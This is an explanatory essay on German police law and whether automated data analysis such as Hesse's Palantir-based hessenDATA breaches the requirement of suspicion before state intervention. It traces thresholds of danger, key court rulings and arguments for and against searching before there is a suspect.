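# Suspicion as a limit on state power, and automated analysis without it

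## What danger and suspicion mean in police law, and how automated analysis works

Police law sets out what the police may do to people and under what conditions. In most constitutional states, an officer who stops, searches, watches or detains someone needs a reason that consists of facts about the situation or the person. Lawyers call these acts interferences, a term for any state act that restricts a basic right, including recording someone in a file or locking them in a cell. The facts that must exist before the police may use a power are called that power's intervention threshold.

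Over the past decade or so, police forces have bought software that joins their databases and searches them for links, patterns or risk scores. This automated data analysis covers everyone on file, including many people who have never given the police a reason to look at them. The search can also come first and produce the reason to intrude on a particular person, which reverses the usual order. Courts, police forces and scholars disagree about whether this breaches the rule of law. Their arguments depend on what counts as a reason and on what the software does with a record. This section starts with the reasons recognised in German law, which grades them unusually finely, and uses the fear of an attack on a large railway station as its example throughout.

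### From a general worry to an arrest

Even when nobody has made a threat, stations pose an abstract danger, because they are crowded and hard to guard, and terrorists have bombed them in other cities. An abstract danger is a type of situation that experience shows tends to end in harm, even though there is no specific case at hand. It justifies general rules that bind everyone, such as a ban on carrying knives on the platforms, but it does not entitle an officer to pick out one traveller and listen to her calls.

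Then an informant reports that a man named Brandt has promised his friends to "hit the main station" before Christmas, and a guard remembers Brandt asking when the concourse is fullest. Brandt is not known to have a bomb, and he has named no day. The police now face an identifiable danger. The Federal Constitutional Court restated the test for this in *Automated data analysis* (2023). Specific facts, not just general experience, must show at least what type of incident threatens and that it will come within a foreseeable time. They must also point to particular people whom the police know well enough to target with surveillance that is largely confined to them. For terrorism, the court accepts a variant in which the type of incident can't yet be foreseen, but a person's own conduct makes it specifically probable that he will commit a terrorist offence before long. The police may watch Brandt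 covertly if the identifiable danger threatens life or something of similar importance.

Weeks later Brandt mixes chemicals in a garage, and one Friday morning he sets out for the station with a heavy rucksack. This is a concrete danger, meaning that in the individual case it is sufficiently probable that particular people will soon harm a protected interest unless the state intervenes. There is no fixed threshold for sufficient probability. German courts require less probability as the threatened harm grows, so a small chance of many deaths can suffice where the same chance of a broken window would not. The police may now stop Brandt, search the rucksack, clear the concourse and take him into custody to prevent the attack.

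A stop is lawful if a careful officer, knowing what the police knew at that moment, would have seen a danger. This is a judgement about the future based on facts already in hand, so what the search turns up doesn't affect whether the stop was lawful. The stop remains lawful if the rucksack holds only laundry, and a stop based only on a hunch is unlawful even if the rucksack turns out to hold a bomb.

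Unlike the police law described so far, criminal procedure deals with offences that somebody may already have committed. Its lowest threshold is initial suspicion, which requires factual indications that an offence has taken place. Once these exist, the prosecution service has to investigate. There is initial suspicion against Brandt well before the Friday, because German criminal law already punishes obtaining explosives to prepare a terrorist attack. To issue an arrest warrant, a judge needs strong suspicion and a further ground, such as the risk that Brandt will flee. On the Friday morning, the same officers may therefore hold him under both bodies of law, in custody under police law to stop the bomb and under arrest in criminal procedure to bring him to trial. For street stops, American and British law use a related standard, reasonable suspicion, which requires specific facts that point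 to the person stopped.

*Grundlagen des Eingriffsrechts zur Gefahrenabwehr* (von Stoephasius, 2014), a teaching text from a Berlin college, distinguishes averting danger from prosecuting crime by aim, object, legal character, legislative power and police organisation. The German states, the Länder, legislate on averting danger for their own police forces, while the federal parliament writes the code of criminal procedure. In practice the line between the two tasks has become harder to see. *Problematische Entwicklungen im Polizeirecht*, by the civil-liberties association Humanistische Union, attributes this to legislators widening criminal offences to cover the mere creation of a danger and letting police use their powers at ever earlier stages, before any concrete danger exists. The association opposes such laws, but Brandt's case supports its first point, because his shopping was already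 a crime.

Besides the threshold for acting, police law limits whom the police may act against. The normal target is the person who causes the danger, here Brandt, or the person in charge of a dangerous thing, such as the owner of a wall about to collapse. The police may act against a bystander only in an emergency, when a serious danger is immediate, neither action against the person responsible nor the police's own means will avert it in time, and the bystander can help without serious risk to herself. For example, they may order a kiosk owner to hand over her shop as a first-aid post while they clear the station, and the state must then compensate her.

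Exceptions existed long before any software. Berlin's police may check the identity of anyone at places they have classified as crime-ridden, regardless of what the person has done. Lawyers call this a suspicionless measure because it affects people who have done nothing to prompt it. The Humanistische Union objects that such checks encourage officers to rely on stereotypes, since they do not have to base their choice on a person's conduct.

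### Where the limit came from

German police did not always need a danger to justify acting. In the early modern states, "good policey" covered the whole welfare of the population. Wolfgang Durner, in *Kreuzbergerkenntnis*, a commentary on the case that changed this, writes that the authorities kept bakers from making their rolls too small and chained offenders at the town pillory. Rulers were not limited by basic rights or a separation of powers, and they needed no statute to act. The Prussian General Code of 1794 defined the task of the police more narrowly, as preserving public peace, security and order and averting dangers to the public or its individual members. But officials soon interpreted "order" to include welfare again, and the Prussian police continued to intervene in nearly every area of life.

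The case that stopped them began in 1879, when the Berlin police headquarters issued an ordinance to protect a monument on the Kreuzberg, a hill near the city. The monument commemorated the dead of the wars against Napoleon. The ordinance banned new buildings nearby that would block the view from the foot of the monument or spoil the sight of it, and the police would set the permitted height case by case. When they refused one landowner a permit for a four-storey house, he sued, and on 14 June 1882 the Prussian Higher Administrative Court ruled in his favour.

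The judges argued largely from the words of the 1794 code. "Public order" did not cover the whole common good, and the drafters had deliberately struck "public prosperity" from the list of things the police were to protect. A grossly ugly building might disturb public order, but a slightly more or less open view did not. The police had the task of averting danger and needed a specific statute for anything beyond it, so if Prussia wanted to stop landowners from building in order to protect the view of a monument, its legislature would have to pass a special law.

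Legal historians often call this the breakthrough of the modern rule of law in policing, and Durner largely agrees. But he notes that the same court had decided a case with almost the same facts in a similar way two years earlier, and that some scholars think the clause of 1794 was never meant to confer powers. There is less dispute that the court's later rulings worked out what a danger is, who counts as causing one and when a measure is disproportionate, and that much of this went into the Prussian Police Administration Act of 1931. The police acts of all the Länder still contain a modernised version of the old clause.

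The act had been in force for less than two years when the Nazi government suspended the basic rights by decree on 28 February 1933. The police could then lock people up in "protective custody" without charge or trial, for their politics or for who they were. A Prussian law of 1936 barred the administrative courts from reviewing the actions of the Gestapo, the secret state police. The police also relied on card indexes. Butz (2024), in *Polizei und Massendaten*, a history and legal study of police information systems, treats the regime's "total registration" as an older police practice that Nazi ideology pushed to an extreme.

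After the war, the occupying powers broke up the central police and moved many administrative tasks to civilian offices. The 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, binds all state power to basic rights and lets anyone whose rights the state violates go to court. The Länder rebuilt their police laws around danger and the person responsible for it.

### When a record becomes an intrusion

Through most of this history, an interference was something a person could feel or see, such as detention, a search or a refused permit. The Federal Constitutional Court extended the idea to information in its census ruling, the *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983). A new law required residents to answer questions about religion, job, journey to work and housing. It also let officials use the answers to correct the civil registers, and let them pass individual data without names to other authorities.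 Many people filed complaints with the court, including some who did not dispute that a state needs statistics.

The judges derived a new right, informational self-determination, from the general right of personality. It means that each person may in principle decide on the disclosure and use of their personal data. A computer can keep a fact indefinitely, retrieve it in seconds and combine it with facts from elsewhere into a nearly complete profile that the person cannot control. Because a harmless detail can become significant once somebody links it to others, the court concluded that no personal data is insignificant under automatic processing. The court also reasoned, without measurements, that people who cannot tell what the authorities know will try not to stand out, and may stay away from a demonstration if their attendance could be recorded. It counted this as a loss for democracy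 as well as for the individual.

The right has limits, since people live in a community and the state needs information. The court upheld the census questions on condition that the legislature add safeguards, but struck down the provisions that allowed officials to pass the answers to the registers and, still linked to individuals, to other authorities. It held that any restriction needs a clear statute and must be proportionate. Courts check, in order, that the measure pursues a legitimate aim, that it is suitable for that aim, that no milder means would work equally well, and that the burden is not excessive for the aim. At the station, a quick look into every bag on the Friday morning would probably pass. Copying the contents of every traveller's phone would fail at the last step if not before, because the burden is excessive.

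Purpose limitation, another rule from the census judgment, matters most for police databases. It allows the state to use data collected for one purpose for another only with a separate justification. If a woman reports a stolen bicycle and leaves her name and number, the police may keep using the entry as a lead, with no fresh danger or suspicion, as long as the same authority pursues the same task and protects the same kind of interest. Using the entry for a new purpose requires its own statute. For data from intrusive surveillance, the Federal Constitutional Court also asks whether the constitution would allow the police to collect the data afresh, by comparably intrusive means, for the new aim. The data must also offer a specific lead in the case at hand. The strictest rules apply to data from bugged homes and secretly searched computers, for which every new use requires a danger as definite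 as the one that justified the original intrusion.

All this requires knowing where a record came from. At the court's hearing in December 2022, the participants agreed that the police did not in practice label their data by origin.

### What the software does

In 2017 the state of Hesse bought Gotham, an analysis platform made by the American company Palantir, and now runs it as hessenDATA. The state had a serious argument for the purchase, because its databases had developed separately, each with its own users, rules and purposes, and people working in one could miss a warning sign in another. The government cited the National Socialist Underground, a neo-Nazi group that murdered people across Germany while the authorities shared information poorly.

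hessenDATA first pools data from different police sources. According to the Federal Constitutional Court, in late 2022 it drew automatically on POLAS, which holds law-enforcement records; ComVor, the case management system for all police matters; and CRIME-ST, which stores data for future investigations. It also used data from seized phones, police messages and telephone connection data. Most of the people in the pool who have done nothing wrong come from ComVor, which contains reports of traffic accidents as well as crimes, including the names of witnesses, complainants and the drivers involved. The Hessian interior ministry told the court that nobody in these files was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because anyone an officer had documented was involved for that reason alone.

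Connection data can bring many more people into an analysis. In a radio cell query, the police ask phone companies which devices a mast served during a given period. The federal data protection officer put the number of records from a single query at around 100,000. The ministry said it used such data only in searches to avert a danger.

The platform stores Brandt, his car, his phone number and his address as separate objects, along with the connections between them. A neighbour who once reported a burglary at that address is linked to the same address object. The software also has to determine whether the "M. Brandt" in an accident report and the "Max Brandt" in a criminal file are the same man. If it wrongly matches them, one person gets the other's history.

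Three members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, described the process to the court in March 2026 for a pending case. They wrote in *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, 2026) that the software builds a new database, whose links and weights are themselves new data, and re-evaluates it whenever something changes. They based this on the statute, Palantir's advertising and press research; Palantir treats how the software works internally as a trade secret.

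The police can pool records without a reason that concerns any particular person, but a statute must permit this and the police must have obtained each record lawfully. Lawyers dispute whether pooling alone interferes with anyone's rights.

In Hesse, police needed a reason connected to a case to open a search. According to the ministry's 2022 description of the practice, facts had to suggest that somebody had committed a serious offence from a statutory list and that similar offences would follow. For some types of crime, the police always assumed that similar offences would follow. They also treated all data on the platform as suitable for every search, without examining each piece. At that time, 2,099 people had access and used the system in about 14,000 cases a year, some 12,000 to prevent future offences and 2,000 to avert a danger. Kurz and colleagues, relying on press research from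 2025, give 15,000 uses a year, or about sixty per working day. The reason for opening a search did not single out anyone among the people whose records were searched. Whether there is also a reason to single out particular people depends on the kind of search.

The simplest kind of automated analysis is matching against a list. Suppose the police find forty names in Brandt's notebook and run them against the pool. The software compares each record with the list, reports the matches (hits), and discards the rest (non-hits) within seconds. The police have a factual reason to search for each listed name, because it was in the notebook. The people whose records don't match have given the police no such reason to check them, but nothing further happens to them.

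A link search starts from a named person and follows the connections outward. From Brandt it goes to his phone, from the phone to the numbers he called, from one of those to a car, and from the car to an accident and the other driver. The police need a reason to search for Brandt but none for the driver, whom the software reaches only through this chain. If each person in the pool had links to twenty others, and none of these overlapped, two steps would reach 400 people and three would reach 8,000. Real networks overlap, so the true numbers are smaller, but the number of steps still matters more than anything the officer knows about the people at the far end. A legislator can cap the steps that the software takes before a human has to intervene, and the Federal Constitutional Court treats such a cap as making the intrusion less severe.

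In a pattern search the officer enters no name. If the informant had spoken only of "someone" and not of Brandt, the police might search for everyone whose phone was near the station on three given evenings, who has rented a van and who has a record for explosives offences. This query still rests on the facts of a case, because an officer chose the features with a particular plot in mind. The software can also work without such a profile, by looking for statistical anomalies in the pool, linking them to further data and showing the officer patterns that nobody had thought to look for. In both versions the police begin without grounds relating to any particular person. The link between a person and the danger first emerges from the processing, and the police then have to decide how much weight to give that link.

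Risk scoring goes further and attaches a value to the result. The software may rank places, such as the stations where pickpockets are most likely to strike next week, and this need not produce any information about individuals. It may also rank people by how dangerous they seem. Some systems use weights fixed by a programmer, such as a set number of points for a conviction. Others learn their weights from past cases and adjust them, so even the police may be unable to say why one person scores higher than another. Hesse's 2018 statute would have allowed scores for individuals, though the court heard that the police neither used the full range of their powers nor intended to. The software can score anyone in the pool without prior suspicion of that person.

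Most of what the police know, however, is in prose: interview notes, chat logs, officers' reports. Software has long been able to search prose for particular words, and language models can also search it by meaning. In a common method, the model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar content, and the system ranks all passages by their closeness to the query. An officer who looks for talk of attacking trains can then find a message that mentions neither attacks nor trains. Unlike in a word search, every passage matches the query to some degree, so somebody has to decide how close a passage must be to count as a hit.

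Hesse removed restrictions on artificial intelligence from its police law in December 2024. The government said it wanted to widen the uses of hessenDATA. The amended law requires methods that work reliably and largely without error or discrimination. Kurz and colleagues think that today's language models cannot meet this standard, because they make too many mistakes and do not reliably give the same answer twice. Officers still need a reason to run a search, but the results can include anyone whose words come close enough to the query, such as a witness or someone who wrote a letter of complaint. The police must log each access to the platform. Kurz and colleagues object that the law does not require logs of the processing inside it, so neither a court nor the data protection officer can later reconstruct whose records a search used.

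## The case for requiring a reason before the state intervenes

Some critics of police data analysis would object to it even if the software never made a mistake. They think the state needs a reason before it turns its attention to a particular person, and that the reason must be something she has done or some connection between her and a danger. A search of everyone on file can't meet this condition, because the police learn who is of interest only after the search.

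Constitutional lawyers, data protection officers and civil-liberties groups hold versions of this view. According to the Humanistische Union's *Lex Palantir gefährdet Grundrechte*, more than a dozen organisations told the federal interior and justice ministries that their bills on biometric searches and automated analysis did not provide for a judge's approval, effective legal protection or human review of the results. Several separate arguments support such demands, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

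### Who has to justify themselves

The best-known argument from liberty comes from the jurist Carl Schmitt's *Verfassungslehre* (1928), a Weimar-era treatise on constitutional law. Schmitt held that liberal constitutions rest on what he called the distribution principle, by which the individual's freedom exists before the state and is in principle unlimited, while the state's power to interfere with it is in principle limited. A companion principle divides state power among separate branches so that the limit holds in practice.

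The principle places the burden of justification on the state. A traveller need not explain why she is at the station, why she carries three phones or why she has come on three evenings in a row. An officer who wants to restrict her freedom must point to a statute that allows it and to facts that meet the statute's conditions. If he cannot, she may walk on, even if her answer would have been useful to him and taken her only ten seconds.

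The idea is older than Schmitt. The French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789 already left people free to do whatever the law did not forbid. German-language writers later described this freedom as a space. In *System der subjektiven öffentlichen Rechte* (1892), Georg Jellinek wrote of a *staatsfreie Sphäre*, a sphere free of the state in which the individual is master. He understood freedom as freedom from unlawful compulsion, not as a condition that existed before there were laws. His sphere therefore protected people from officials who acted without a statute, but gave them little protection from a parliament that passed one.

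Austria put much the same idea into its constitutional texts. A Basic Law of 1867, still in force, lists the rights of citizens, and the constitution of 1920 allows the administration to act only on the basis of statutes. But Hans Kelsen, who helped draft that constitution, rejected the idea of a natural sphere of freedom. In his theory, people are free only in the sense that the legal order leaves some of their conduct unregulated.

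The Basic Law made the sphere harder to shrink in West Germany, because it binds parliament as well as the police. The Federal Constitutional Court held in 1958 that basic rights are above all the citizen's defence against the state. In 1969 it wrote of an "inner space" where a person can withdraw and others leave her in peace. Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, a Social Democrat who later joined that court, put the distribution principle at the centre of the liberal theory of basic rights in a much-cited essay of 1974. He also thought the theory took too little account of the social conditions people need to use their freedom. In the 1980s the constitutional lawyer Bernhard Schlink defended the classical reading, that a basic right obliges the state to justify each interference.

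Lawyers who read basic rights this way can also speak of an *eingriffsfreier Raum*, a space free of interference. The phrase suits the modern state better than Jellinek's because it doesn't suggest that the state is absent. A city paves and lights the street outside the station, but it is an open question whether its police may record who walks there. Staff, in *Sicherheitsrisiko durch Gesetz*, treats the defence against state power as the usual way of thinking about basic rights. She discusses a 1999 judgment on telephone surveillance by the intelligence service, then turns to the constitution's division of powers among authorities, which matters because people also lose protection when one agency takes over another's work.

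However, the picture of intervention as entry into a space fits databases badly, because the police can join two records without entering anything. The picture survived because, after the census judgment, the state had to justify looking at a file just as it had to justify entry.

### A person owes no account of herself

The presumption that people obey the law is closely related. Unlike the presumption of innocence, which protects people already accused of an offence by the state, it covers everybody else. Hans Lisken, a former police president of Düsseldorf and one of its most persistent defenders, argued that a free state treats its citizens as honest until facts suggest otherwise, and that it abandons this principle when it checks people's identity indiscriminately. The Federal Constitutional Court used similar wording in its decision of 18 December 2018 on number-plate readers, holding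 that citizens should be able to move about without having to account for their honesty.

The presumption requires the state to give a reason before it intervenes, however honest or dishonest people are, so it would hold even in a town full of smugglers. It also explains why police law protects bystanders so strongly.

A threshold also gives a court something to examine. When the police put Brandt under surveillance, a judge can ask whether the informant reported the threat, whether the guard's memory fits it, and whether together they make an attack specifically probable. If the statute had allowed surveillance of anyone who uses the station, the judge could ask little more than whether Brandt had used it.

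In 2015, Hamburg's higher administrative court criticised the police practice of declaring "danger zones" in which officers could check people without a specific reason. *Predictive Policing* (2019), an article in a Humanistische Union journal, reports that the court objected to the police deciding for themselves when the conditions for interfering with someone's rights were met, and that judges could not properly review "police experience" as a ground. The Federal Constitutional Court later treated checks at such places as constitutional, though only in passing, in its number-plate decision. Critics complained that it had approved a power that leaves courts almost nothing to review.

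Finally, when the threshold is known, people know they can avoid police attention by behaving lawfully. Without one they have to guess. Someone who fears a pattern search for vans and evening visits to the station may start hiring cars elsewhere or stop meeting friends there, though neither activity is wrong. Researchers disagree about how far people actually change their behaviour under surveillance. Even if people don't adapt, the argument keeps some force, because they still can't know which lawful conduct will count against them.

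### Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, 1999

A German state court considered these arguments in a case about roadside identity checks. As Schengen countries removed controls at their shared borders, several German Länder responded by letting police check people further inland without suspicion, a practice known as *Schleierfahndung* (roughly "veil search").

In February 1998, Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, on the Baltic coast next to Poland, introduced a law that let police carry out extensive checks on anyone, without a specific reason, within 30 kilometres of the border, on transit roads anywhere in the state, in international transport facilities such as ports, and in coastal waters. The best account of what followed is in the *4. Tätigkeitsbericht* of the state's data protection commissioner (Landesbeauftragter für den Datenschutz Mecklenburg-Vorpommern), who took part in the dispute and opposed the law.

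Two committees of the state parliament had heard experts on the bill, among them a former police president, several professors, a research assistant from the Federal Constitutional Court and the commissioner himself. All of them objected on constitutional grounds. They said the bill greatly lowered the threshold of a concrete danger, which they regarded as part of the rule of law, and abandoned the distinction between people who cause a danger and people who don't. They also said that large numbers of blameless citizens would come under police scrutiny and could not foresee when they would have to identify themselves. Because officers could already run names through the national police database, an unmanageable number of people would also lose track of which of their data the police held and used. Parliament passed the bill as drafted.

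Several residents then complained to the state constitutional court, which ruled largely in their favour on 21 October 1999 (LVerfG 2/98, recorded in the DFG-Projekt Landesverfassungsgerichte und Justizialisierung's *Verfassungsgericht Mecklenburg-Vorpommern Entscheidungen (1996-2017)*). The court found a violation of the right to informational self-determination, which the state's constitution guarantees. It concluded from the individual's claim to freedom that the police may not subject her to a measure without a sufficient link between her and a threat to a protected interest. German lawyers call this link, which makes it fair to hold the danger against her, the *Zurechnungszusammenhang*.

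The court then worked out what this required in different places. On transit roads outside the border strip, the police could no longer check just anyone. The legislature had to give a sufficient reason for checking the individual, list offences typical of organised crime, and set a threshold, such as police intelligence and experience indicating cross-border organised crime on that road. It also had to create procedures for establishing the general threat.

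The police could still stop anyone in the border strip, in international transport facilities and at sea, and ask for papers. But they needed further grounds to take the person to a station, search her and her belongings, or process the data they had gathered. Any use of such data needed its own rules.

The judges accepted that being near a border was reason enough for a short question, even without suspicion, and they required more as the intrusion grew. The judgment is therefore less sweeping than its admirers sometimes suggest, but also harder to dismiss, because it left the police a usable tool. In one respect, though, the protection was short-lived. Seven years later, in the Humanistische Union's *Neues Sicherheitsgesetz von Mecklenburg-Vorpommern steht nicht im Einklang mit der Verfassung* (2006), the lawyer Fredrik Roggan pointed out that a new police law in the same state allowed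 drivers to be registered automatically at any time, without being stopped or noticing.

### Bavaria disagrees

Green members of the Bavarian parliament relied on the 1999 judgment when they challenged a similar law in their state. Bavaria's constitutional court, the Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof, rejected the challenge and upheld checks without suspicion in its *Entscheidung vom 28. März 2003* (2003). Both sides spelled out what they thought the state owes to a person who has done nothing.

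The Greens argued that the legislature needed more than a legitimate aim and had to prove that the checks were indispensable. They said police law had traditionally met that burden by requiring a concrete danger and a person responsible for causing it. They argued that uninvolved people had a constitutional right to be left alone as a matter of principle. In their view, the law reversed rule and exception by burdening masses of people who had caused no danger in order to find a few who had. Federal border police had established the identity of 280,728 people in the first half of 2000 and found 2,288 cases of illegal entry, about one in 123. The Greens wanted to limit where the police could make such checks and what could follow, not to abolish them all.

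The Bavarian government argued that there was no presumption of honesty for a court to apply and that only an overall weighing of interests mattered. It said the checks were directed against "unknown" people rather than innocent ones, and served to overcome the uncertainty of policing a road. The state parliament added that no constitutional rule binds a legislature to the traditions of police law.

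That last point is a good one. Administrative judges and scholars developed the doctrine of a link between person and danger over decades, but its age doesn't make it constitutional law. The doctrine's supporters have to show that something in the constitution requires it, and for this they go back to the distribution principle. The government's point about "unknown" is weaker. An officer at the roadside always stops a known driver in a known car. He doesn't know whether she has done anything, but that is true of everyone.

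The two sides also disagreed about whom to count. The government put the chance of a check at about 1 in 1,000 on transit roads near the border and 1 in 10,000 on those further inland. The Greens replied that what mattered was how many people the police could lawfully check, because each of them has to live with the possibility. They said a citizen could be sure of avoiding trouble only by staying at home or carrying identity papers that no law required her to carry. The government answered that a fully predictable check would be useless. Both claims are true, and they explain why the compromise in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern relied on police intelligence about particular roads, which limits who can be checked without revealing to smugglers where the checks will be. Saxony settled for a similar rule in July 2003, under which police outside the border strip must base checks on a plan documented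 beforehand.

Not all of the government's arguments apply to automated analysis. Low odds of being checked can't justify a database search, since the software compares every record in the pool every time. But the government also stressed that the police store nothing about a driver whose check turns up no suspicion, apart from a log entry if they queried her name. It could make the same defence for records that a program checks and discards.

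### The preventive state

The dispute over road checks reflected a larger worry about where the law was heading. In a 1986 essay, Dieter Grimm, who soon became a judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, distinguished averting a particular danger from preventing dangers from arising at all. The state can begin prevention at any time and against anyone, because almost any situation could become harmful, so people can no longer keep the state at a distance by obeying the law. Grimm also saw the ordinary controls on the state weakening. Parliament cannot specify in a statute what officials may do if nobody yet knows what they will be looking for, and a proportionality test does little to limit them if the aim is as broad as "security".

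Erhard Denninger, a law professor in Frankfurt, gave the development its name in *Der Präventions-Staat* (1988). He described a shift in what people expect from law, from legal certainty, which let citizens know what the state might do to them, to the security of everything the law protects, such as life, health and property. A state can more or less achieve legal certainty, but it can't achieve complete safety, so a state that pursues safety always has a reason to do more. Lisken, who edited a standard handbook of police law with Denninger, raised the same concern about the police's growing demand for data.

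*Predictive Policing* accepts that police work was always preventive, since averting danger is the police's traditional task, but it describes a growing number of efforts to act well before any danger is in sight, especially since the attacks of September 2001. The record in Germany is more mixed than Denninger's label suggests. Legislators did allow the state to intervene earlier, and the Federal Constitutional Court accepted this, but it required specific facts even for the earliest covert measures.

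### From the roadblock to the database

In late summer 2026, a series of posts on Verfassungsblog, a blog on constitutional law, applied these older arguments to Palantir's software. Trapp (2026), in *Die Vermessung des Verdachts*, opened the series by asking what changes when software helps determine what the state sees and where it directs its attention. Singelnstein and Dankenbring (2026), in *Palantir als Türöffner für die Dystopie*, answer that the police look more efficient but are acquiring a new form of social control. They argue that mass analysis and risk forecasts push this control ever further ahead of concrete dangers, which may eventually change the standard for state intervention. This is Grimm's argument applied to software, and the software matters because it removes the need for an occasion. A detective starts work when something has happened, but forecasting software, according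 to *Predictive Policing*, analyses crime data continuously, so its calculations have no particular trigger.

Such forecasts need not involve personal data. Many police forces in German-speaking countries have used them to predict burglaries, on the theory that professional burglars soon return to the area of a successful break-in. *Predictive Policing* concedes that this can intrude less than an officer's hunches or a camera, but warns that because the forecast marks a neighbourhood as risky without identifying the burglar, officers on patrol rely on their own idea of what a burglar looks like.

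The connection between person and danger that the court required in 1999 is harder to find in a link search than at a roadblock. A chain of phone numbers and cars may tie a driver to Brandt, but only after the police have searched her record. Brüning (2026), in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, criticises a federal draft for criminal investigations on similar grounds. The paper argues that the draft sets its thresholds too low and requires no judge's approval, and that the technology increasingly influences which patterns count as suspicious and which investigations follow.

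A further argument doesn't depend on any theory of freedom. For most of the history of policing, watching people took so much work that the effort itself protected them. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, argues that automated analysis needs limits from human rights law because the limits set by human capacity are becoming obsolete. Officers who once had to search by hand could now scan all the data at once. If a detective needed half an hour to find and read each file, checking the estimated 400 people within two steps of Brandt would take him five weeks, and he would do it only for a plot he believed in. With a platform like hessenDATA, he can do it in an afternoon, even without a strong suspicion.

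In the American article *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014), Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani estimated that covertly following a suspect with five cars costs about 275 dollars an hour. That is more than 700 times the cost of a GPS tracker left on the suspect's car for 28 days, which they put at about 36 cents an hour. They proposed a rule of thumb for courts that a new technique probably violates people's reasonable expectation of privacy if it makes the same surveillance at least ten times cheaper.

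This argument is vulnerable because cost is a poor measure of intrusion. Five officers who follow a woman for a month learn much more about her than a tracker does, and a cheap search that discards nearly everything may burden people less than an expensive one. Nor does anyone have a right to an inefficient police force. But the argument can survive these objections if read as a point about statutes. Legislators who wrote broad powers in the age of paper files could count on the police to use them sparingly. If the cost of using a power falls almost to nothing, the old wording permits far more than anyone had considered, and parliament has to decide again. Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2026), in *Ein neues Betriebssystem des Staates*, extend this point from money to procedure, arguing that efficient software can remove bureaucratic friction that served as a control. A written request to another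 department takes a day, but it also means that a second person reads the reason. Kelber (2026), in *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat*, adds that power shifts from citizens to the state and from the state to the companies that supply the systems.

### Exceptions the view has to live with

If the state always needed a reason connected to the person, some ordinary practices would be unlawful. German police may stop any driver to check their licence, vehicle and fitness to drive. Border guards check everyone's passport. Tax offices may audit any business without suspecting it of wrongdoing. In each case, people who have done nothing wrong have to account for themselves, and few liberals are troubled by this.

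Defenders of the threshold have a fairly good reply. A motorist has chosen to do something dangerous that requires a licence, and the check concerns that activity. The Federal Constitutional Court reasoned in its number-plate decision that a risky activity, and the particular responsibility that comes with it, can itself be the reason for a check. The powers also stay narrow. An officer at a traffic stop can ask for a breath test, but needs facts that point to alcohol or drugs before having blood taken. A tax audit begins with a written order that the business can contest. If the auditor comes to suspect the owner of a tax offence, he may not continue that part of the audit until the owner knows that criminal proceedings have begun.

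The reply works less well for borders, since travelling abroad endangers nobody. The justification there is that a state may control who enters its territory, at a line that everyone can see. Controls further inland have no such line. In the Bavarian case the government argued that even a strip 30 kilometres deep was too shallow, because a car could cross it in 15 to 20 minutes and its occupants would then feel safe. Pressure to widen the exception also came from the European Commission, which in May 2017 urged member states to make more use of proportionate police checks in border areas and along main traffic routes, according to the Landtag Mecklenburg-Vorpommern's *Verdachtsunabhängige Kontrollen durch die Landespolizei* (2017).

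The exceptions refute the simplest version of the view, that a check without suspicion always breaches the rule of law. On a more careful version, the state may check an activity without suspicion if the person has taken it up and the check stays within that activity, but it may not check people as such. The police data pool in Hesse fails this test for many of the people in it. A witness to a burglary has not taken up any risky activity, and a search that goes from her statement to an accident report and then to a phone number is not confined to any one activity.

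Schmitt joined the Nazi party in 1933, and the following year he defended the murders Hitler had ordered in the Röhm purge as an act of justice by the leader. His description of the liberal tradition, which he disliked, can be accurate whatever he went on to do. Böckenförde and Schlink could therefore use his formula without adopting his politics, even if it seems odd to rest the liberty of citizens on it. Schmitt's hostility to the tradition does point to a real weakness in it. In *Verfassungslehre* the distribution principle belongs to the part of a constitution that restrains the state, and for Schmitt this part depends on a political decision that the restraints do not bind. The decree of February 1933 showed how fast basic rights can vanish when no court can enforce them. Liberal lawyers who kept the principle therefore attach great weight to judges, and to thresholds that judges can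 apply.

The most common objection to such limits is that they protect offenders. The data protection commissioner in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern complained as early as 1999 that people were publicly maligning informational self-determination as *Täterschutz*, protection for perpetrators. One reply is that a threshold still lets the police pursue anyone they have grounds to pursue, and that they often have grounds but fail to act. The IPS Journal's *The terabyte trap* gives the example of an attacker in Berlin. The authorities had already classified him as an Islamist threat, and the Federal Criminal Police Office's risk assessment tool had rated him as high risk. On this account, the state had plenty of data but no clear rule about when to intervene.

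The Berlin example is only a partial reply, though. The Bavarian government listed nearly 40,000 successful checks for 1999, most of them under the power to check without suspicion, and more than 25,000 arrests. It admitted that it had not counted the unsuccessful checks and could not say how many of the successes it owed to that power alone. Still, some of the people arrested would presumably have driven on if officers had needed a suspicion first. Anyone who defends a threshold that binds the police has to accept that it will let some offenders pass. The Berlin example also doesn't address plots where each authority holds one piece of the information and nobody has put the pieces together, as happened with the National Socialist Underground.

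## The case for searching before there is a suspect

The police learned about Brandt because an informant talked. If his friends had kept quiet, the guard would have had no reason to remember a man asking when the concourse was fullest, and nobody would have looked at Brandt until the Friday morning. People who want the police to be allowed to search before they have a suspect argue from cases like this. They point out that the travellers at the station have rights too, and doubt that a rule meant to protect those travellers from the police should also protect a man who plans to kill them.

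### The duty to protect

The best-known phrase for this position, "the basic right to security", comes from *Das Grundrecht auf Sicherheit* (1983) by Josef Isensee, a constitutional lawyer in Bonn. The Basic Law lists no such right. Isensee derived it from Thomas Hobbes's account of why we have a state, in which people give up the private use of force and the state must protect them from one another in return. On this view, a traveller has a right to be left alone by the police unless they have good grounds, and a right to have them try to stop other people from killing her.

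The second claim changes how a court weighs a police power. If security is only a public interest, the government must justify limiting an individual's right. If security is also a right, a parliament must also justify refusing the police a useful power, because people on both sides have rights at stake.

The Federal Constitutional Court has partly accepted this argument. In 1975 it struck down a law that allowed abortion in the first twelve weeks, because the state must protect life against attacks by other people as well as refrain from taking it. Two years later left-wing terrorists kidnapped Hanns Martin Schleyer, the president of the employers' association, and his family asked the court to make the government release the prisoners the kidnappers wanted freed. The court confirmed the state's duty to protect Schleyer's life but left the choice of means to the government, partly because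 terrorists could otherwise predict what the state would do. The kidnappers murdered him two days later.

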